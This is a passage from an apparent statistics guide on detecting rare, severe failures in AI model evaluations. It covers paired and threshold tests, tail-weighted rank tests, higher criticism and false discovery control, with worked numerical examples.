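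The p-value can depend heavily on how many failures the two arms share. In an invented example, the control model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the treated model fails on 30 of the same 1,000. If no prompt fails in both arms, the coin-toss calculation compares 30 with 20 and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.20, about the same as Fisher's test. If 19 of the 20 control failures recur in the treated arm, the calculation compares the 11 prompts that fail only in the treated arm with the 1 that fails only in the control arm, and gives 0.006.

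Kübler and colleagues show that the power depends on

δ × √(N / f),

where δ is the difference between the two rates, *N* is the number of prompts, and *f* is the share of prompts on which the arms disagree. For failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the disagreement is smallest when every prompt that fails in the better arm also fails in the worse one. The evaluator then needs about 15,800 prompts, a third of the 47,000 per arm in the unpaired design. If failures strike at random with the same low probability on every prompt, almost none will overlap and pairing saves almost nothing. Pairing helps most when the same vulnerable prompts fail again and again.

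The formula also implies that an evaluator can use fewer prompts. Removing prompts on which the two models always agree leaves the test's power unchanged, and Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out prompts that are unlikely to produce a disagreement. They found a way to remove almost half of one large benchmark while keeping most of the informative questions. The remaining prompts no longer give the overall failure rate, so an evaluator who needs that figure has to keep the full set.

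In the Astra card, the monitoring model flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or higher and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times on the same 54,218 tasks. These totals don't show how many tasks were flagged for both models. If there was no overlap, a paired test compares 73 with 34 and gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0002, and any overlap would make the p-value smaller. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, as long as the tasks are independent. The test does not show whether the monitor judged both models equally well.

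### Counting scores above a fixed threshold

In the running example, an evaluator could count any score above 4 as a failure. About 1 in 32,000 control cases scores that high, compared with 1.7% of treated cases. With almost no failures in the control arm, Fisher's two-sided test needs at least six in the treated arm to reach significance. For an 80% chance of at least six, the expected number of failures must be about 7.9, which takes about 470 cases per arm (7.9 / 0.0169). Comparing averages takes 1,950 cases per arm.

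| Threshold | Control cases above it | Treated cases above it | Cases needed per arm | Cases needed if every score rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1,400 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.1% | 460 | 99,000 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.7% | 470 | 2.4 million |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 790 | 170 million |

At a threshold of 2, ordinary high scores in both arms obscure the effect, and at 5, half of the affected cases fall below the threshold. Thresholds between 3 and 4 give almost the same result in the running example.

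The last column shows the disadvantage of a high threshold when the intervention raises every score by 0.1. Comparing averages requires only about 1,570 cases per arm, but counting scores above 4 requires more than two million, because the shift raises the share of cases above that threshold only from 0.0032% to 0.0048%. A threshold of 3 requires about 99,000, which is still far too many for most evaluations but 24 times fewer. An evaluator who is unsure how the intervention will act therefore has reason to prefer the lower threshold.

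These figures apply only if the evaluator fixes the threshold before seeing the treated scores. Someone who tries many thresholds and reports the one with the largest difference is running many tests, and will get false positives more than 5% of the time. The evaluator can safely choose the threshold using earlier data from the control model. A threshold with practical meaning, such as the point at which a response would really help an attacker, is even better because the count then measures something that matters.

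### A trial whose main outcome proved rare

Evaluators do not always know in advance that an outcome will be rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do work relevant to making viruses. Over eight weeks, 153 participants worked on harmless stand-ins for the real procedures. One arm had only internet access, and the other also had leading language models of the time. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

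The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the language-model arm to succeed, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. But only 5 of 76 people (6.6%) succeeded with the internet alone, and 4 of 77 (5.2%) with language models. Because there were so few successes, the researchers replaced their planned test, which was based on the normal distribution, with a one-sided Fisher test before learning who was in which arm. The p-value was 0.759.

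Despite this result, the language models may have made a difference. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the rate with language models could be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. An increase of more than 20 percentage points, which the researchers had planned for, is therefore very unlikely, but a doubling is still possible. The planned increase was only slightly more than a doubling of the baseline they expected. Hong and colleagues estimate that their test had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. By the sample size formula for averages, detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per arm, four times as many as took part.

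More common outcomes gave more information. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm (one-sided p = 0.059). The researchers also divided four of the laboratory tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The language-model arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because someone who fails an early step cannot complete the later ones. In an exploratory analysis of each person's furthest step, the estimated probability that language models helped ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

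## Rank tests for strong effects on a small share of units

Counting scores above a threshold works well in the running example, but the evaluator has to fix the threshold in advance, and a score just above it counts as much as the worst score in the data. Rank tests need no threshold because they replace each score with its rank among all scores from both arms. Some versions give almost all the weight to the highest ranks. In the running example, these versions have nearly as much power as counting scores above a well-chosen threshold, and they lose much less power if the intervention raises every score a little.

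### From rank sums to tail-weighted scores

Frank Wilcoxon published the rank-sum test in 1945. The evaluator ranks the scores of both arms together, from 1 for the lowest to *N* for the highest, and adds up the ranks in the treated arm. Reshuffling the arm labels shows how often chance alone would produce a sum that large.

Suppose a developer trains six models with a new method and six without it, then gives each model a severity score. The last two columns list rank scores that give more weight to high ranks.

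| Rank *r* | Severity | Arm | (*r*/13)⁴ | C(*r* − 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | Treated | 0.726 | 330 |
| 11 | 38 | Treated | 0.513 | 210 |
| 10 | 31 | Treated | 0.350 | 126 |
| 9 | 25 | Treated | 0.230 | 70 |
| 8 | 20 | Control | 0.143 | 35 |
| 7 | 18 | Control | 0.084 | 15 |
| 6 | 17 | Control | 0.045 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Control | 0.022 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | Control | 0.009 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | Control | 0.003 | 0 |
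| 2 | 11 | Treated | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | Treated | 0.000 | 0 |

The treated ranks add up to 45, compared with an average of 39 over all reshufflings. Of the 924 ways to choose six runs from twelve, 182 give a sum of 45 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.197. The four worst runs are all treated, but so are the two mildest, and their low ranks offset the high ones. A permutation test on the averages, 29 against 16, gives a p-value of 0.061.

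Conover and Salsburg proposed a different score in 1988, for medical trials in which only some patients respond to a treatment. As Luo, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Inference with interference between units in an fMRI experiment of motor inhibition*, recount, the idea goes back to Erich Lehmann, who studied one special case of partial response in 1953. Let F(x) be the probability that a control score is at most *x*. In Conover and Salsburg's model, the corresponding probability for a treated score is

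(1 − ε) × F(x) + ε × F(x)ᵃ.

Because F(x)ᵃ is the probability that the highest of *a* independent control scores is at most *x*, a fraction ε of treated units score as if each were the worst of *a* control units, and the rest score like ordinary controls. A score of *x* is 1 − ε + εaF(x)ᵃ⁻¹ times as likely with the treatment as without it. When ε is small, the most powerful rank test adds up F(x)ᵃ⁻¹ over the treated units. The evaluator does not know F, so the test uses r/(N + 1) instead, where r is the unit's rank among all N units. Setting *a* to 5 gives the score [r/(N + 1)]⁴, and setting it to 2 gives Wilcoxon's test, which is Lehmann's special case.

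In the example, the treated runs have a total score of 1.82 out of 2.13. Of the 924 reshufflings, 32 give a total at least that high, so the p-value is 0.035.

W. Robert Stephenson derived nearly the same weights in a different way. His score for rank *r* is the binomial coefficient C(r − 1, s − 1), the number of groups of *s* units in which the unit with rank *r* is the worst. With *s* = 2, the score is r − 1, and the test is again Wilcoxon's. With *s* = 5, the twelve runs form 792 groups of five, and the treated scores add up to 736, the number of groups in which a treated run is the worst. Only the 28 reshufflings that put all four top ranks in the treated arm give a total that high, so the p-value is 0.030. All these p-values are one-sided, and because the arms are of equal size, doubling them gives the two-sided values. None of the four two-sided tests is significant at the 5% level.

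A trial at the Mayo Clinic produced a similar pattern in real data. O'Brien (1985), in *Comparing Two Samples*, describes 29 patients with a chronic nerve disease who received either real or sham plasma exchange, a procedure that filters the blood. The researchers had expected that it might help only a minority. A rank-sum test found no significant difference (p = 0.249), partly because some treated patients were among those who got worse. But the five largest improvements all occurred in the treated group, which would happen by chance 2.5% of the time. O'Brien calls this count "somewhat ad hoc", and one sham patient with a very large improvement would have reduced it to zero. His main proposal, a regression that lets the proportion of treated patients follow a curve as scores rise, gave p = 0.027.

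### How many cases the tests need

The sample size for a Stephenson test follows from the formula for averages, applied to the rank scores. In a large sample, dividing the ranks by N + 1 gives values *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Stephenson's score is proportional to uˢ⁻¹. This score has an average of 1/s. Its standard deviation, which Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) give in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, is

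√(1/(2s − 1) − 1/s²) = (s − 1) / (s√(2s − 1)).

An affected case in the running example lands near the top of the list, where the score is close to 1. The average treated score therefore rises by about ε(1 − 1/s). Putting this difference and the variance into the formula for averages gives

n ≈ 15.7 / (ε²(2s − 1)) cases per arm.

With ε = 0.02, this is about 13,000 cases for Wilcoxon's test and 4,400 for *s* = 5.

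The approximation holds only while *s* is much smaller than 1/ε, because affected cases also displace each other from the top ranks. For *s* = 60, the short formula gives 330 cases per arm, but a fuller calculation that accounts for this displacement gives about 570. A sample of 570 contains about 11 affected cases, and the one ranked eleventh gets only a little over half the weight of the one ranked first. The fuller calculation raises the figure for *s* = 5 slightly, to 4,500. These figures and the table are our own calculations.

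| Test | Cases per arm, running example | Cases per arm if every score rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of averages | 1,950 | 1,570 |
| Wilcoxon (*s* = 2) | 13,000 | 1,640 |
| Stephenson, *s* = 5 | 4,500 | 2,060 |
| Stephenson, *s* = 10 | 2,200 | 2,800 |
| Stephenson, *s* = 20 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Stephenson, *s* = 60 | 570 | 8,500 |
| Count of scores above 3 | 460 | 99,000 |

In the running example, Wilcoxon's test and the Stephenson test with *s* = 5 both do worse than a comparison of averages, even though they are meant to suit unusual data. They do worse because ranks discard how far an affected case moves. Each affected case moves up by five standard deviations on the severity scale, but in a rank-sum test it can rise only to the top of the list, which is 1.7 standard deviations of the rank scores above the middle. For Stephenson's test the general limit is √(2s − 1) standard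 deviations, or three for *s* = 5. The test overtakes the comparison of averages when *s* reaches about 12.

Conover and Salsburg's exponent suits a much milder effect than the one in the running example. It fits affected cases that score like the highest of five control cases, which is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the control mean. A typical affected case in the example scores 5, about what an evaluator would expect from the highest of 2.4 million control cases.

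The last column shows that higher weights require more cases if the evaluator has misjudged the effect. When every score rises by 0.1, the test with *s* = 60 needs 8,500 cases per arm, over five times as many as a comparison of averages but less than a tenth of what a threshold of 3 needs. The test with *s* = 10 is a reasonable compromise, since it needs between 2,000 and 3,000 cases in either situation.

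An advantage of discarding the size of the jump is that the ranks stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. In the SHARP study of socially sensitive prompts, the concentration of harm depended on a logarithmic transformation of the graders' ratings. A rank test on the prompt scores would give the same p-value with or without that transformation.

*Increasing Power for Observational Studies of Aberrant Response* (2019) describes a related test, the aberrant rank test, which Rosenbaum and Silber introduced in 2008. The test gives a score of zero to units that don't pass a chosen threshold and ranks the rest. In the paper's example, stunted growth in children, a child who would be of healthy height with or without the treatment is not evidence of stunting, even if the treatment changes that height by a centimeter. An evaluator who cares only about responses above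 a certain severity could use the test in the same way.

### Bounds on how many units the intervention affects

A p-value does not show how large an effect is or how many units it reaches, and for a long time the tail-weighted tests gave only a p-value. As Rosenbaum explained in *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007), statisticians had derived these tests to detect very small departures from the null hypothesis, and the derivation supplies no plausible family of effects from which to build a confidence interval. Rosenbaum instead used Stephenson's scores, which are almost the same as the earlier scores but count something concrete.

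In the example of twelve runs, a version of this method that Luo and colleagues describe compares each treated run with every possible set of four control runs. There are 15 such sets for each of the six treated runs, so there are 90 comparisons, and the treated run is the worst of the five in 60 of them. Some of these 60 would have happened without the new method. Nobody can observe how many, but reshuffling shows that the number would exceed 50 only 4.2% of the time. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the new method is responsible for at least 10 of the 60.

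Luo and colleagues used such counts on brain scans of 58 people who had to press a button on some trials and hold back on others. The treated trials were the ones that called for holding back. The researchers expected only some of these to show an effect, because a distracted person, or one who had already pressed the button, might not show the expected brain activity. Each of the 22,440 trials could influence the next, but the method remains valid because it compares the whole experiment with a hypothetical one in which nobody received the treatment.

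*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) gives a more direct interpretation of these tests. The individual effect on a unit is the difference between its score with the intervention and its score without it, only one of which is ever observed. The null hypothesis of a permutation test is usually that every individual effect is exactly zero, which critics have dismissed as implausible. The paper proves that many one-sided tests, including the comparison of averages and the rank tests above, are also valid for the null hypothesis that no individual effect is *positive*, whatever the mixture of zero and negative effects. A significant result is therefore evidence that the intervention made at least one unit worse, even if it improved many others.

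The choice of test matters when gains for some units cancel losses for others. In simulations of 120 units, the comparison of averages and Wilcoxon's test had almost no power to detect a harmed unit when the average effect was zero or negative. Stephenson tests with larger values of *s* detected harm in those conditions.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the largest individual effect. The evaluator subtracts a constant *c* from every treated score and repeats the test. If the result is still significant, the evaluator can conclude that at least one individual effect is larger than *c*. In the twelve-run example with *s* = 5, the three highest scores are still in the treated arm after subtracting 10 points, and the p-value is below 0.10, so the developer can be 90% confident that the method raises the severity of at least one run by more than 10 points.

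To bound the number of affected units, the evaluator makes the assumption least favorable to finding harm. To test the claim that the method made only one run worse, the evaluator assumes it was the run with the highest treated score, moves that score to the bottom of the list, and recalculates. The treated arm still holds the top three places, as it does in 84 of the 924 reshufflings, so the p-value is 0.091. At 90% confidence, the method therefore made at least two runs worse, counting any control runs that it would have made worse. Moving a second score to the bottom raises the p-value to about 0.27, so the data do not support a claim of three or more. Caughey and colleagues proved that all such bounds, for every number of units and every size of effect, hold simultaneously at the stated confidence level, so no correction for multiple tests is necessary.

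Their main application is a study of shoe workers exposed to benzene, a solvent that can damage chromosomes. They matched 20 exposed workers with 20 unexposed people from the same area by age, drinking and smoking, and compared the percentage of cells with gaps in their chromosomes. With *s* = 10 and 90% confidence, exposure harms at least 15 of the 40 subjects, including unexposed people it would have harmed. It adds at least five percentage points for at least nine of them. The largest individual effect is at least 14.2 points. Comparing averages or using Wilcoxon's test gives a lower bound of about 11 points.

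The tests differed more on rearranged chromosomes, a rarer kind of damage. Wilcoxon's test gave a p-value of 0.239, and Stephenson's gave 0.027. However, benzene exposure was not assigned at random, although the analysis treats the matched groups as if it had been. An unmeasured difference between shoe workers and their neighbors could account for part of the result.

AI developers can often assign the intervention at random, for example by sending random requests through a filter. If they assign it separately within groups, such as types of task, they can use Su and Li's extension, which ranks scores within each group (*Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies*, 2022). To test a training method, they would have to assign whole training runs at random.

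### Outliers, ties and the choice of *s*

The more weight a test gives to the top ranks, the more it depends on a few cases. Suppose one of the six control runs had by chance scored 70, above every other run. The treated arm would then hold ranks 8 to 11 instead of 9 to 12. The p-value of the Stephenson test with *s* = 5 would rise from 0.030 to 0.41, while Wilcoxon's would rise from 0.20 to 0.41. Caughey and colleagues saw the same problem when they gave one of their 120 simulated units an extreme score in both arms. The power of tests with moderate *s* barely changed, but tests with very large *s* lost much of their power. They suggest *s* = 10, and note that Conover and Salsburg had found that values between 5 and 6 were optimal when a small fraction of units responds.

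When a language model grades severity, an outlier may be a grading error. A person can check the highest-ranked outputs, provided that person does not know which arm each output came from.

Ties are another difficulty, because many graders use a scale with only a few levels and hundreds of outputs can tie. Ties at the highest level matter a great deal to a tail-weighted test, but ties among harmless outputs hardly matter because low ranks get almost no weight. Caughey and colleagues break ties at random, which keeps the test exact, but two analysts can then get different p-values from the same data. They warn against breaking ties by the order of the data file, since files often list all the treated units first. The alternative is to give tied units the average of the scores for their ranks. If the grader records only pass or fail, every rank test with averaged scores becomes Fisher's exact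 test, so the choice of *s* has no effect.

Choosing *s* is the hardest problem in practice because the best value depends on the size and spread of the effect, which the evaluator does not know. As with thresholds, the evaluator cannot simply try several values and report the best result. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which sacrifices more power than necessary when the tests are as similar as these.

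### One test from several rank statistics

Kim and colleagues solve this by including the search over *s* in the test. The evaluator picks a few values of *s* in advance, calculates the p-value for each, and takes the smallest. The evaluator then repeatedly reshuffles the arm labels and redoes these calculations to find how often chance alone would produce a smallest p-value at least that low. This frequency is a valid p-value. A second version uses the largest standardized rank statistic instead of the smallest p-value.

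In the twelve-run example, Wilcoxon's test gives a p-value of 0.197 and Stephenson's gives 0.030. Of the 924 reshufflings, 35 give a p-value of 0.030 or less on at least one of the two tests, so the combined p-value is 0.038. This is slightly higher than the p-value from Stephenson's test alone, but the developer doesn't have to choose between the tests. The Bonferroni correction would give 0.061.

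The paper's application is an experiment on a training course about electric circuits for fourth-grade teachers. There were 164 teachers in the treated arm and 69 in the control arm, and the outcome was the improvement in their test scores. Kim and colleagues calculated how many of the 233 teachers benefited or would have benefited, with 90% confidence:

| Rank statistic | Share of teachers who benefit |
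|---|---|
| Wilcoxon (*s* = 2) | at least 34% |
| Stephenson, *s* = 6 | at least 52% |
| Stephenson, *s* = 10 | at least 50% |
| Stephenson, *s* = 30 | at least 21% |
| All four combined | at least 50% |

An analyst who had chosen *s* = 30 could have concluded that the course might help only a small minority. The figures are lower bounds, so they do not contradict each other, but some are much less informative.

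The 50% figure comes from an analysis that treats the teachers as one pool, although the experiment assigned them at random within seven research sites. When Kim and colleagues took the sites into account, their two combined methods still did best, giving bounds of 31% and 34% compared with 28% for the best single statistic. The bound that matches the experiment's design is therefore about a third of teachers rather than half.

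Stephenson's scores also work poorly when groups differ in size. With *s* = 5, the top score is 3,876 in a group of 20 but only 126 in a group of ten, so large groups dominate the total, and a group with fewer than five members contributes nothing. For grouped data, Kim and colleagues therefore use powers of r/(n + 1), where *n* is the size of the group, which is the same form as Conover and Salsburg's score. *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (2026) has since applied the combined test to 23 experiments with between 2 and 44 groups each.

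None of the applications described here is an AI evaluation. The closest to machine learning is outlier detection, the subject of *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023). The paper ranks the scores of a batch of new data, which may contain outliers, together with the scores of reference data. For outliers that score like the highest of *k* ordinary items, it gives a rank statistic that is close to Conover and Salsburg's and, for *k* = 2, equivalent to Wilcoxon's. An evaluator could treat severe outputs as the outliers and the control arm as the reference data, which would make the test the same as those above.

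## Combining many separate comparisons

The tests described so far pool results from different prompts. An evaluator who samples each prompt many times in both arms, as Xu and Wu did with 50 answers per question, can instead compare the arms on each prompt separately. When failures are few, this requires an exact test. With larger counts, the evaluator can use a z-score, which is the difference between the prompt's two failure rates divided by the standard error of that difference. Either method gives a p-value for each prompt. But a thousand prompts will give about 50 p-values below 5% even if the intervention changes nothing, so the evaluator needs a way to judge all the p-values together.

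*Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) recounts an illustration of the problem from the statistician John Tukey's 1976 class notes. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level. A senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

### Four ways to combine p-values

Suppose an evaluator tests ten prompts for an increase in failures and gets these one-sided p-values:

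0.012, 0.018, 0.025, 0.04, 0.31, 0.45, 0.58, 0.70, 0.83, 0.94.

The sum test, often called Stouffer's method, divides the sum of the z-scores by √n, where *n* is the number of prompts. If nothing has changed and the prompts are independent, the result follows a standard normal distribution. Here the z-scores add up to 5.45, which gives 5.45 / √10 = 1.72 and a p-value of 0.042. Prompts that improved have negative z-scores, so they offset prompts that got worse.

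Fisher's method adds up logarithms instead:

F = −2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

If nothing has changed, F follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom and a mean of 2n. Each prompt therefore contributes 2 on average, but one with a p-value of 0.0001 contributes 18. In the example, F is 36.9, which gives a combined p-value of 0.012.

The Bonferroni test applies the correction from the previous section to the smallest p-value, which gives 10 × 0.012 = 0.12. It does not use the other three low p-values, but it remains valid however strongly the prompts depend on each other.

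Higher criticism looks for an excess of low p-values without fixing in advance what counts as low. Tukey had proposed testing whether the share of results significant at 5% was higher than chance would produce. Donoho and Jin extended this to every significance level up to some limit. The evaluator sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, calculates

HCᵢ = √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

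for each one, where p₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th lowest, and takes the largest value. The share of p-values at or below p₍ᵢ₎ is i/n, while the share expected by chance is p₍ᵢ₎ itself. HCᵢ is the difference between them in standard deviations.

| *i* | p₍ᵢ₎ | i/n | HCᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.2 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.3 | 5.57 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 5.81 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1.30 |

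The search usually covers only the lower half of the list. The maximum here is 5.81, because four of the ten p-values are at or below 0.04, where only 0.4 would be expected by chance. If nothing had changed, ten independent p-values would reach a maximum that high 3.1% of the time. Fisher's method gives the strongest evidence in this example because an effect on four of ten prompts is not rare.

In longer lists, a single p-value can dominate higher criticism. Chance produces a p-value of 0.00004 or less in 4% of lists of 1,000, which makes HC₁ at least 4.8. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) gives a simulated 5% critical value of 4.77 for 1,000 tests, so the smallest p-value causes most of the false positives. The review often recommends a modified version that ignores p-values below 1/n, which lowers the critical value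 to 3.17.

### The detection boundary

To compare these methods, Donoho and Jin used a model in which an unknown few of *n* z-scores are shifted. Each z-score comes from the mixture

(1 − ε) × N(0, 1) + ε × N(μ, 1).

The affected fraction and the shift both depend on *n*:

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n),

where log is the natural logarithm, β measures how rare the affected prompts are and *r* how strong the effect is. Chance alone produces a highest z-score of roughly √(2 log n) among *n* prompts. When *r* is below 1, a typical affected prompt therefore scores lower than the most extreme unaffected ones.

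For β between 1/2 and 1, there is a boundary on *r*:

ρ(β) = β − 1/2 if β is at most 3/4, and (1 − √(1 − β))² if β is above 3/4.

As *n* grows, some test can separate the two situations with an error rate that approaches zero if *r* is above ρ(β), but every test becomes useless if *r* is below it. The likelihood ratio test is the best test above the boundary, but the evaluator must know β and *r* to use it. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism, which does not require those values, also succeeds everywhere above the boundary.

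| β | Affected prompts in 1,000 | Affected prompts in 1,000,000 | Tests that reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | More than 32 | More than 1,000 | Sum, higher criticism |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 6 to 32 | 32 to 1,000 | Higher criticism |
| Above 3/4 | Fewer than 6 | Fewer than 32 | Smallest p-value, higher criticism |

The sum fails when β is above 1/2 because the affected prompts add about n^(1−β) × μ to it, which is less than its random variation of about √n. Fisher's method also fails in this range for *r* up to 1. When effects are more common (β below 1/2), *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* (Stoepker, Castro and colleagues, 2020) recommends looking at methods such as Fisher's, because higher criticism does poorly there in samples of realistic size.

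When the sparsity exponent is between 1/2 and 3/4 and the effect is weak, the best evidence comes from scores near 2μ, twice the typical score of an affected prompt. Donoho and Jin simulated a million tests, of which 1,000 were shifted by 2.04. About 21 affected and 23 unaffected tests should score above 4.07, nearly double the number expected by chance. In the simulation, higher criticism clearly separated data with the effect from data without it. By our calculation, a one-sided Bonferroni test would have detected the effect 42% of the time, and a test based on the sum of the scores 65% of the time.

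The boundary describes what happens as *n* goes to infinity, so it does not give the power of a test on any actual list. Donoho and Jin warn that the number of tests needed can be enormous. In one calculation, with *r* = 0.05 and β = 1/2, higher criticism must eventually succeed as *n* grows. But even with ten billion tests, the expected excess of high scores was 2.3 standard deviations, less than the 2.5 that the statistic typically reaches by chance.

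The model also assumes that the evaluator knows how unaffected scores behave. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) compares two arms in which every underlying rate is unknown. The boundary value of *r* then doubles, so the change in each affected category must be √2 times as large to be detectable. A z-score that divides by the standard error of the difference already accounts for this. When counts are small compared with log n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 prompts, the boundary has a different shape, and nobody has shown that higher criticism is optimal.

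The running example has the same form as Donoho and Jin's mixture, with severity scores in place of z-scores. If the evaluator knew the control distribution exactly, each treated case would have its own p-value, and a two-sided Bonferroni test would need only about 85 treated cases, compared with 460 cases per arm for counting scores above 3. In practice, the evaluator would need thousands of control cases to estimate how often a control score passes the Bonferroni threshold of 3.4, because only about one in 3,400 does.

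### A thousand prompts, ten of them affected

An example evaluation has 1,000 independent prompts, and the intervention raises the z-scores of ten of them by the same amount, μ. As before, the target is 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

In the sum test, the ten prompts raise the standardized sum by 10μ / √1,000, or 0.316μ. This must equal 2.80, so the shift μ must be about 8.9 standard errors in every affected prompt. The Bonferroni test requires only one z-score beyond 4.06 in either direction. A shift of about 3 standard errors gives each affected prompt a 15% chance of passing that threshold, and so an 80% chance that at least one of the ten does. With 100 outputs per arm and failure rates near 50%, a shift of 3 standard errors is a difference of 21 percentage points, and a shift of 8.9 is a difference of 63 points.

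| Affected prompts out of 1,000 | Shift needed, sum | Shift needed, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

Ten prompts in 1,000 corresponds to β = 2/3, where, in theory, higher criticism can detect slightly smaller shifts than the smallest p-value can. The boundaries are 1.52 for higher criticism and 1.57 for the smallest p-value. By a rough calculation, higher criticism also needs a shift of about 3 to reach 80% power. At a shift of 1.52, the Bonferroni test has only about 10% power. For evaluations of this size, using the Bonferroni test instead of higher criticism sacrifices almost no power.

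### Coarse p-values, related prompts and shared graders

Real evaluations depart from the model in several ways. One is that small samples limit how low a p-value can go. With five outputs per arm, the lowest possible one-sided p-value on a prompt is 1/252, or 0.004, even if all five treated outputs fail and no control output does, so a Bonferroni test over 1,000 prompts could never be significant. With 50 outputs per arm, a prompt that never fails in the control arm must fail at least 14 times in the treated arm, a rate of 28%, to reach significance.

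Prompts on which neither arm fails have a p-value of 1 and add nothing to Fisher's statistic. Fisher's method assumes that each prompt adds 2 on average under the null hypothesis, so 900 such prompts would create a shortfall of 1,800 that the other prompts would have to offset. A common fix is to use the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. A prompt with no failures then has a p-value of 0.5 and adds 1.4. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) derives limits that keep Fisher's method valid with this substitution, and finds the modified method substantially more powerful for many kinds of count data.

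Dependence between prompts is more dangerous because it can create false positives. If every pair of z-scores had a correlation of just 0.01, the standardized sum over 1,000 prompts would have a standard deviation of 3.3 instead of 1, and the sum test would give a false positive 55% of the time. Similar wording can cause such correlations, and so can a training run that happens to be slightly worse on everything. With one training run per arm, a significant result may therefore reflect only chance differences between runs, like those Fraser and colleagues found.

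When the evaluator knows which prompts are related, pooling them can make an effect easier to detect. Donoho and Kipnis (2021), in *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism*, consider effects that occur in whole groups. Combining each group's data into one p-value makes the effect stronger relative to the noise. Suppose the 1,000 prompts form 200 groups of five, and the ten affected prompts make up two complete groups. If the random variation is independent within groups, a Bonferroni test on the groups can detect a shift of about 1.7 standard errors per prompt instead of 3.

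Using the same grader for every comparison can also link their errors. Suppose a language model used as a grader wrongly marks a polite phrase as a failure. If the intervention makes the treated model use that phrase more often, failure rates will appear to rise on many prompts at once. Hiding which arm produced each output does not prevent this error, but checking a sample of the flagged outputs by hand can reveal it.

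### Calibration by reshuffling

A permutation test solves coarse p-values if the evaluator reshuffles the arm labels among the outputs to each prompt and recalculates every p-value and the combined statistic after each reshuffle. Galili, Kipnis and Yakhini (2023) used this approach in *Detecting rare and weak deviations of non-proportional hazard in survival analysis* to compare deaths in two groups of patients over many short time intervals. Standard critical values for higher criticism were too strict for their exact tests, and calibrating the test to the discrete data made it much more powerful.

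The p-value depends on how the evaluator reshuffles the data. In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in patients with two types of leukemia. They got a p-value of about 0.00005 by assuming normally distributed scores, but about 0.01 by reshuffling the data. Even 0.01 may be too low, because they reshuffled each gene separately, which destroys any correlations between genes. Moving whole patients between the groups would have preserved those correlations.

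The same applies to training runs. If variation between runs affects many prompts at once, the evaluator has to reassign all of a run's results between arms together. With three runs per arm, the two-sided p-value then can't be lower than 10%, however many prompts there are, and with one run per arm the test is impossible.

Some evaluations have no control arm and are only meant to find prompts or users that stand out from the rest. Stoepker and colleagues developed a permutation version of higher criticism for this case, which shuffles observations among the prompts or users. The test requires more than one observation per prompt or user, because reshuffling single observations leaves the statistic unchanged. It also assumes that observations from all unaffected prompts or users have the same distribution, which is not true of prompts that differ in difficulty.

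### Naming the prompts that changed

A significant combined test shows that something changed, but developers usually want to know which prompts to fix, and identifying those requires a larger effect. If ten prompts each shift by 3 standard errors, the Bonferroni test has 80% power to detect a change, but on average only one or two of the ten exceed its threshold. To identify each affected prompt with 80% probability, the shift would have to be about 4.9 standard errors.

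The Bonferroni threshold is so strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. A developer who plans to investigate every flagged prompt can often tolerate a few. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts, with the share counted as zero if there are none. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for controlling it in 1995. The evaluator chooses a limit *q*, sorts the p-values, and finds the largest *k* for which

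p₍ₖ₎ ≤ q × k / n.

The procedure then flags the *k* prompts with the lowest p-values as changed. When ten prompts are affected and *q* = 5%, this lowers the shift needed from 4.9 to about 4.4.

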